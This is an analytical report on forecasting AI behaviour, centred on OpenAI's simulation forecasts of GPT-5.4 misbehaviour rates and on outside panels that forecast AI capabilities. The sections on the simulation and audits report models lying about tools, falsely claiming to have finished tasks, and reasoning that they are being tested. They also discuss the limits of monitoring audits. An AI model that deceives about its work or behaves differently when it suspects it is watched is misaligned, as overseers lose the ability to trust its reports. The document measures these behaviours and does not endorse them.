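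The card estimated that GPT-5.4 would have lower rates than GPT-5.2 for eight of the 11 behaviours. The research team later published rates showing that eight of the 11 had risen, and the card had the direction right for only four. According to the card, real rates should be lower than its estimates, which left out OpenAI's other safety systems, such as filters outside the model. But the team observed higher rates than the card had estimated for ten of the 11 behaviours. Sexual content, for example, occurred 110.2 times per 100,000 replies, compared with an estimate of 47.1.

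This comparison is rough. The two documents also give different rates for GPT-5.2, which suggests that OpenAI selected the conversations or graded them differently. OpenAI used the estimates mainly to look for large declines in behaviour, and concluded that "very significant increases" were unlikely. That conclusion is debatable, because the rate of hateful content roughly doubled and the rate at which GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional dependence rose about two and a half times, though both remained below 40 per 100,000.

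### Successes and misses

The next table shows the amended forecasts for all 20 behaviours, ordered from least to most accurate. All rates are per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the ratio error.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | Forecast | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Praising or assisting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
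| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
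| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 |
| Reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Other disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2 |
| Claiming to have finished a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 |
| Helping with non-violent crime | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.1 |
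| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |

The best forecast was for lying about tools, which includes inventing search results. The rate of this behaviour more than tripled, and the forecast was within 5% of the outcome. A developer would want to know about such an increase before release. However, the forecast of 198.2 comes from the April amendment, so we can't tell from it what OpenAI expected when it released the model.

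The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5, but the no-change forecast had almost the same median error. The simulation was within a factor of two for 15 behaviours and the no-change forecast for 13. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and observed rates, over 60 comparisons from three releases. Even a no-change forecast would correlate well with the outcomes, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next.

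All five forecasts that were off by more than a factor of two were too low, which is the worse direction for a safety forecast. Some of them were for non-trivial behaviours.

Three behaviours largely decided the test of H1, and the differences on the other 17 almost cancelled out. Likelihood loss gives more weight to common behaviours and to very large misses, so the simulation lost heavily on fabricated facts and calculator hacking and gained heavily on lying about tools. With differences of these sizes, the p-value could have fallen below 0.05 only if the simulation had won on all three. The result for H1 therefore does not show that the method has skill, but it is only weak evidence that the method has none.

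The team argues that the simulation is most useful when rates change substantially. It had a smaller ratio error than the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the other nine. The team attributes this to many rates barely changing and to a fixed bias in the simulation, which puts it at the greatest disadvantage when "no change" is nearly right. This is plausible, but the comparison favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast must be off by a factor of at least 1.5 on behaviours selected for changing that much. A developer deciding whether to release a model does not know which behaviours those will be.

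### Why the largest errors occurred

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the outcome was 35.2. A forecast of no change, at 11.0, would have been much closer. Williams and colleagues write that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

To find the cause, they compared three rates for each behaviour:

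1. GPT-5.4's rate when it continued old GPT-5.2 conversations, which was the forecast.
2. Its rate when it continued conversations from its own period of public use, again in the simulator.
3. Its rate in real use.

The first two rates differ only in the conversations they come from, so a gap between them reflects a change in what users asked or in the earlier replies. The second and third rates come from the same kind of conversation, so a gap between them is due to the simulator.

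The simulator caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The team says that with a perfect simulator its largest error would have been about 2.5. It could make this estimate only in retrospect, because the calculation requires conversations that do not exist until the model is in use. The team suspects the main cause of the simulator's errors was generating the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users. It says it has since fixed this, but a future forecast will have to show whether the fix worked. Web searches and other tools are also hard to reproduce, because their results change over time.

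The team also concludes that it should probably have used only the most recent conversations. It replayed GPT-5.2 conversations from 11 December to 31 January to forecast rates in mid-March. When it later examined weekly rates for the three earlier models, it found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. OpenAI altered its standing instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

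The variation also means that a model's misbehaviour rate in the second and third weeks after release may differ from its rate two months later, even if the model has not changed.

### The 92% figure

In the study's best-known result, deployment simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. The 13 cases are the changes of at least a factor of 1.5, across three releases, in the nine behaviours that both methods cover. The forecasts were blinded for only one of those releases.

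| Release | Large changes: simulation | Large changes: prompts | All changes: simulation | All changes: prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (retrospective) | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| GPT-5.2 (retrospective) | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| GPT-5.4 (blinded) | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Total | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |

For the blinded release, the simulation got the direction of change right in all four cases. Random guessing would have a 1 in 16 chance of doing the same. Across all nine behaviours, the two methods did equally well. The simulation wrongly forecast small decreases in harassment and sexual content, while Challenging Prompts got the direction right for both.

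The team counted ties as mistakes, which accounts for three of the prompts' six misses among the large changes. In all three releases, no model failed any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts predicted neither a rise nor a fall. Counting ties this way is fair to a developer who needs an answer either way, but when the prompts did predict a direction for a large change, it was correct seven times out of ten.

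OpenAI's public statements are less precise than the paper. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (16 June 2026) says that the company "pre-registered" its GPT-5.4 forecasts and that those for earlier models were retroactive. It does not mention that the team changed the forecasts after the release or that H1 failed. It compares the simulation with the no-change forecast only for behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which it calls the most important. A forum post by Williams and colleagues attributes the 92% to "our GPT-5.4 study", although nine of the 13 cases come from earlier models. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* says that the team fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the outcomes, then gives the 92% without saying that most of the cases behind it come from the retrospective tests.

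The paper is more candid than any of these accounts. It labels the earlier tests as retrospective, lists the direction of every forecast and reports that H1 failed, so readers can separate the blinded results from the rest.

### New kinds of misbehaviour

H3 was about misbehaviour the team was not yet tracking. An audit of the roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour that occurred at least ten times.

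How rare a behaviour can this rule out? If its true rate would produce ten cases on average, chance alone would leave it below ten in almost half of all samples. The rate therefore has to be higher before the team can be confident of seeing ten. The team accepted a 5% overall chance of missing something and assumed that there were at most ten new kinds of behaviour. This leaves a 0.5% chance for each, so the detection limit is the smallest rate θ for which

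Pr[Binomial(N, θ) < 10] ≤ 0.05/10

where N is the number of conversations. The condition holds when a sample would contain about 20 cases on average, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.00286%, or one in 35,000. For every billion replies, this would still allow some 28,600 incidents of a kind that nobody had noticed.

The calculation also assumes that the audit detects every new kind of behaviour that occurs ten times. The only evidence for this is that the automated audit, run retrospectively on simulated GPT-5.1 replies, would have caught calculator hacking before that model's release. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited. According to OpenAI, calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour it had measured in any of the releases, so the audit had many chances to detect it. The audit might be much worse at detecting a subtle behaviour, particularly one that looks harmless in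 any single reply.

H3 also describes an audit of real conversations after release, but developers want to find new problems before a model is released. OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs exactly that often has a 37% chance of never appearing in 200,000 simulated replies.

### How well an outsider could do

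Because nobody outside OpenAI can replay its private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

Forecasts made from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the team used recent private conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more, while guessing would be right in 50%. An outsider could therefore probably get the rough size of most rates right, but would often be wrong about whether a new model misbehaves more or less than the last one.

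An outsider would also lack the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not publish. When the team withheld this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. The effect probably varies by behaviour, since a reply can look honest to a grader who cannot see that the model's reasoning contradicted it.

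In the companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, a wide margin, although the rates ranged over a factor of about 10,000. When the model's reasoning was unavailable, the errors in forecasting concealed uncertainty were about three times as large.

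The errors were much larger for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished. They averaged about 37 times those for the other behaviours, probably because a few extreme misses dominate the average. WildChat contains little of this kind of work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. As more people use models for long tasks, old chat records will become less useful for forecasting how those models behave.

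These WildChat results are probably better than an outsider could achieve. Sheahan and Carroll ran the models with ChatGPT's safety systems, which an outsider using only the public API might not be able to reproduce. None of the three registered hypotheses concerned WildChat, and OpenAI's researchers both made the forecasts and held the data used to score them. An outsider could publish a WildChat forecast for the next model, but no one outside OpenAI could score it until the company released the real rates.

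Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. An OpenAI model judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, an automated auditing tool developed by Anthropic, and the two rankings of those models almost matched, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The researchers acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. A second judge gave nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model and may have favoured them too. The researchers also suggest that both methods may mostly measure ordinary faults, such as invented facts, in which case their agreement would be little evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour.

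### Coding agents and later use

The method is hardest to apply to agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools. A coding agent may issue hundreds of commands, and the result of each depends on the files and network services it uses. The team cannot test an unreleased model on live systems, because the test could leak data or destroy files.

Williams and colleagues used a model to simulate the results of the agent's commands. They gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier commands and results, and read-only access to some network services. They then showed a judge model a real and a simulated continuation side by side and asked it to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate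 expected from guessing. The team had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for both the simulator and the judge, and GPT-5.4 was used for both, so a different judge might notice differences that this one missed.

The team applied this to about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees to forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave inside the company. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories in this test, and refers readers to the GPT-5.5 system card for their descriptions. The paper gives the forecasts for GPT-5.5 but not the rates after deployment, so it does not show whether the better tool simulation fixes the errors found with GPT-5.4.

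No outside group seems to have published a replication by October 2026. A direct one would require access to ChatGPT conversations. There has also been little public discussion. Under the forum post by Williams and colleagues, a reader asked what makes a model in a simulation suspect that it is being tested. The reply mentioned tool errors and files that change unexpectedly, and suggested that these are why models voice the suspicion less often in simulation than in real use. If so, the simulator produces fewer of these surprises than real use does, and could miss any misbehaviour they provoke.

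## Outside panels that forecast AI capabilities

People outside the AI companies can forecast how well future models will score on public benchmarks, even though they cannot test unreleased models. Since 2021, several organisations have collected such forecasts from AI researchers and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. Most panel members neither build the models nor run the tests, so their forecasts are independent. The forecasts are also usually blinded, because nobody has yet measured the outcome. Most of these panels underestimated progress, although respondents to a survey about 2025 were much more accurate.

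### The first contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, recruited forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that typically pays people according to a proper scoring rule. They forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two benchmarks that attracted the most attention were MATH, a set of competition problems without multiple-choice options, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level. Each benchmark had a prize fund of $5,000.

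The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, as Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the actual score was about 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low. The forecasters did better on the other two benchmarks. Recognition of actions in videos improved somewhat faster than they expected, and recognition of images altered to fool the model improved somewhat more slowly.

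The size of the MATH error depended on the question's closing date, because Google published its Minerva model's score of 50.3% that day. The record until then had been about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high and a forecast of no change would have been almost exact. But the forecasters also underestimated longer-term progress. They had predicted a score only slightly above 50% for June 2025, which Minerva almost reached three years early. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and the group had given only about a one in four chance of a score above 50.3% by then.

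Hypermind's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain part of the MMLU error. Eli Lifland, who had published his own forecasts, estimated a 40% chance that, without the limit, his 90% interval would have included the MMLU result. He thought the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile.

For the second round, Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters, who had an extra month and could have read his reasoning, did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside the range they expected. His ranking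 of the groups covers only two benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about which kind of forecaster is best.

The dates for the 2024 and 2025 questions have also passed, but nobody seems to have published a full scoring of them. The original MATH forecast for 2025 was clearly too low, since models passed it at least two years early.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts debated their forecasts and could revise them. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

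| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long passages) score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than forecasts that assumed no change or continued the trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but not that it beat the trend. The institute attributes the success of the simple methods partly to questions about quantities that change slowly and about unlikely events that did not happen.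 This comparison is therefore of little use for judging forecasts of AI benchmarks, which moved quickly.

The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. For example, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

Starting in late 2024, AI Digest, a publisher that explains AI trends, asked its readers to forecast AI progress through the end of 2025. The 421 respondents were mostly junior, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. AI Digest and two other organisations analysed the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The table shows the best score when the survey opened and, where it changed, the score after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The last column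 shows the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the outcome.

| Benchmark | Starting score | After o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
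| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

These medians were much more accurate than a forecast of no change, except on SWE-bench Verified, where the median missed by about 7 points and the no-change forecast, which uses the score after o3, missed by about 9. The curves that Pimpale and colleagues fitted in February 2025 had errors similar to the medians' on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but a much larger error on RE-Bench. However, the RE-Bench outcome of 1.13 comes from one model's results on only five of the seven tasks.

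The interval figures suggest good calibration, but they cover only five outcomes. All the respondents forecast the same result on each benchmark, so one surprising result could have made most of their intervals miss at once. Fewer than half of the respondents gave any valid interval.

The almost perfect median of 40% on FrontierMath is also partly luck, because it combines two groups of forecasts whose errors mostly cancelled out. The median forecast was around 30 points too low before the o3 announcement and around 10 points too high afterwards. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that by the end of 2024, o3's reported score of 24% had already exceeded the earlier group's median forecast for the end of 2025.

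Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores for the year ahead, but their forecasts were no more accurate than those of respondents who expected such machines later.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. Some industry members may know about unreleased models, so the panel is not strictly an outside one, but its median forecasts show little sign of such knowledge. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

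Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest problems. *LiveCodeBench Pro*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that the best model solved none of the hard problems without external tools. The median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That score is more than twice the 2026 forecast and reached the 2030 forecast about five years early.

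This error is less dramatic than it looks, because the section had only 15 problems. According to a note below the institute's post, GPT-5.2 solved five, while four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 16% of the time. The question was also about the best score by any model, so each new model is another chance for a lucky score to raise the answer. The 2030 forecast was probably too low, but one result on 15 problems cannot establish by how much.

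In April and May 2026 the panel forecast AI models' 80% time horizon, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. The best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's median and about five sixths of the way from 1.5 hours to the experts' median.

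The experts' longer forecast implies that progress will slow sharply. A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December means a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert gave a 50% chance of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, which would require only one and a quarter more doublings in the following three or four years. The median superforecaster expected that horizon by 2028. Medians of separate questions need not be perfectly consistent, but a gap this large suggests that the experts either expected a slowdown or did not compare their two answers.

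The institute also asks when more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defines this as a commercially available system that outperforms even top professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it happens. Here the panel both makes the forecast and decides the outcome, so a member who had publicly forecast a late date might be slow to agree that the system had arrived.

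### Biological risk and the virology test

The most consequential error in the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts was about biology. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters when an AI model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test measures how well someone can diagnose what went wrong in a virology experiment. Most expected this to happen after 2030. But the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top virologists as of April 2025, within months of the survey.

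o3's lead over typical experts was large. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test. The comparison with the best team is more demanding, and it rests on a later study in which the institute and the non-profit SecureBio measured how well teams perform.

The forecast mattered because the participants had said that reaching this threshold would raise their estimate of the danger. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the risk would fall back to about 0.4% if AI companies adopted safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders.

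The virology forecast could be scored within months, but the risk forecasts may never be. They concern 2028, and a year without such an epidemic would be only about 1.2% more probable if the risk were 0.3% than if it were 1.5%. It would take many such years to show which figure was better, and the models and safeguards would have changed by then.

Other forecasts, of biological capabilities, have been both too low and too high, so it would be a mistake to revise them all upwards. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, and it did. But Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory trial. Forecasters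 seem to have underestimated AI's ability to answer questions about experiments and overestimated how much it helps people carry them out.

### Does missing inside information explain the errors?

Outside forecasters do not know when a company will release a model, how well it has done in internal tests, or how much effort the company will put into elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get the model's best performance. If this missing information caused most of their forecasting errors, the company's own forecasters should be much more accurate.

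Some errors fit this explanation well. After the o3 announcement revealed a result that only OpenAI and its partners had known, the median FrontierMath forecast in the AI Digest survey rose by about 40 points. OpenAI had also commissioned the benchmark and could see most of its problems and solutions, so its staff knew far more about the likely score than the survey's respondents did. A participant in both the Hypermind contest and the persuasion tournament wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's second report that they had not forecast MMLU because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public. GPT-4 set the record that decided the 2023 question, so this person practically knew the answer. Another reader objected that prediction markets should welcome inside information. Inside information would make the market's forecast more accurate, but the forecast would no longer be blinded or show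 how well outsiders can predict.

Forecasters also made errors because they missed or misused public information. In the first stage of the persuasion tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, though Minerva had just scored 50.3%. Steinhardt thinks they did not take Minerva into account, possibly because they ran out of time. Hypermind's forecasters had at least as much public information about MMLU as the Metaculus crowd but did much worse.

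Old starting figures caused some errors too. AI Digest told respondents that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualised revenue of $4.7 billion, a figure based partly on data from August 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates that revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. Tripling that estimate would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion, so the old data explain a fairly small part of the error.

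The virology error had little to do with unreleased models. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, already beat the median virologist. Anyone could have used that model, but test results showing its ability were not available. Forecasters mainly needed those results, which an outside laboratory could have produced just as well as a developer could.

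Forecasts in the AI Digest survey depended on what respondents expected companies to do and publish, as well as on what they thought models could do. Some respondents expected companies to train their models specifically to do well on SWE-bench Verified, and the median forecast was too high. Many thought companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores that might attract scrutiny, and the median forecast was 20 points too low.

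Inside information would also have helped less with long forecasts than with short ones. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* dates GPT-5.2 Pro to 11 December 2025, while the LiveCodeBench Pro survey was still open. An OpenAI employee might have known that the 2026 forecast of 14% was too low. But forecasters should not have needed advance knowledge of one model to expect more than 33% by the end of 2030. That error was about the general speed of progress, which a company's staff may judge better than outsiders but have no inside information to settle.

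### When the measure fails

Even a well-registered forecast is hard to score if the measure stops working before the outcome is known. METR estimates a model's time horizon from its success on tasks of different lengths, and says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes most of the longest tasks, too few harder ones remain to show where it starts to fail. If one forecaster predicted a horizon of 20 hours and another predicted 60, and METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16, nobody could tell which forecast was closer.

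Forecasts below the measurement limit can still prove wrong. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a mid-January forecast of the 50% time horizon already seemed clearly too low by early March. A forecast that was far too high might not have been refuted, because METR could not have measured the true horizon precisely enough.

A benchmark can also stop measuring the ability forecasters had in mind. OpenAI withdrew from SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because it no longer considered the benchmark a good measure of coding ability. Other organisations still publish scores, so a forecast of "90% on SWE-bench Verified" can still come true. Epoch AI had earlier cited analyses that found errors in perhaps 5% to 10% of the problems. If those errors make correct solutions fail, a very good programmer should score at most about 95%, yet Vals AI lists a score of 97.0%.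 Either the errors were rarer than that or some models had learned the answers that the faulty tests accept. In the second case, a forecast could predict the score correctly but still be wrong about coding ability.

The people who maintain a measure sometimes change or remove it. OSWorld's maintainers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the period that AI Digest's respondents were forecasting. About a tenth of the tasks also rely on live web data. AI Digest had also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and the median respondent gave this a 40% chance. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the question had no answer.

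Vague rules cause similar trouble. Soon after the June 2023 deadline for the MATH forecasts, researchers reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could run code. The earlier record was 69.6%. Readers of Steinhardt's report disagreed about whether such results should count in later Metaculus questions. One said the questions assumed no calculator, since a model with one can solve some problems by trying every possible number. A comment on an older Metaculus question had stated this rule, but the newer question may not have included it.

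When a measure fails, organisers often cancel the question. Metaculus annulled the part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, a question with 143 forecasters, that covered the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Cancellation is fair to individual forecasters but can distort a panel's record. If models outgrow a benchmark because they improved faster than expected, cancelling the question removes a case in which most forecasts were probably too low.

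A better rule would score forecasts against whatever can still be learned from the failed measure. If METR can establish only that a horizon exceeds 16 hours, organisers can score the probability each forecaster gave to that outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gave it 70% would score -0.36 and someone who gave it 10% would score -2.30. This requires forecasters to submit full probability distributions instead of single figures, and organisers to register the rule in advance.

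## Predicting AI experiments before seeing the results

Forecasts of a single experiment avoid most of the problems that affect forecasts of benchmark records, which can go wrong because a company delays a model or the benchmark stops working. The researchers choose the design and the measure, run the experiment, and ask other people to predict the result while it is still secret. The predictions also record what people believed beforehand, which is hard to reconstruct once they know the answer.

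### METR's trial with experienced programmers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR tested whether AI tools make skilled programmers faster. Between February and June 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They chose their own tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features. Each task took about two hours, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

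For each task, the developer first forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. Those who could mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. To estimate the effect, METR fitted the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

where T is the time the task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random error. Including F adjusts for the difficulty of the task. The estimated change in completion time is e^β - 1.

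METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies, to predict this estimate. It told them about the study's design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI.

| Forecast or estimate | Change in completion time | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | -39% | 58 |
| Machine-learning experts | -38% | 57 |
| Developers, before each task | -24% | 43 |
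| Developers, after the study | -20% | 39 |
| Baseline of no effect | 0% | 19 |
| Measured result | +19% | – |

The developers and both groups of experts got the direction of the effect wrong, and a forecast of no effect would have been much closer than any of theirs. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the experts' average forecasts are far outside it.

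METR paid the experts for accuracy. They gave their forecasts as a ratio, the time without AI divided by the time with it, and most could earn

max(0, $50 × (1 - (true ratio - guessed ratio)²))

The true ratio was about 0.84. An expert who predicted a 39% reduction (a ratio of 1.64) would have earned about $18, while one who predicted no effect would have earned about $49. Becker and colleagues point out that this rule is improper, because the payment never falls below zero. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60% chance that the ratio is 1 and a 40% chance that it is 4. Guessing the average, 2.2, would earn nothing in either case, while guessing 1 has an expected payment of $30. The rule therefore rewards some experts for guessing one possible value instead of their average. This flaw probably doesn't explain why two separate groups made almost the same large error.

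A more likely explanation is that the experts relied on earlier experiments. Becker and colleagues cite two that found speedups of 56% and 21% on coding tasks, and the experts' averages fall between these figures. But those experiments used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server. METR's developers worked on projects they already knew very well, which averaged over a million lines of code. The researchers found some evidence that both the projects' size and the developers' familiarity with them contributed to the slowdown. The experts were wrong about this setting, but not necessarily about programming in general.

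The developers greatly overestimated AI's average benefit, but they were better at predicting how tasks would compare. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They could also roughly tell which tasks suited AI, as it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time (at least a third).

After finishing the work, the developers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time. They did each task only once, either with or without AI, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way.

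The measurement was not blinded, because the developers knew when they were using AI and reported their own times. Unconsciously shading their reports to match their forecasts would have pushed the result toward a speedup, so this bias is unlikely to have produced the slowdown. The size of the slowdown also depends on the analysis. A simple comparison of average times gives 34%, because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder.

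### What METR found later

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in a February update that AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. For the new developers, the estimate was 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer.

METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because enthusiastic users of AI avoided the experiment. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger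 than its estimates.

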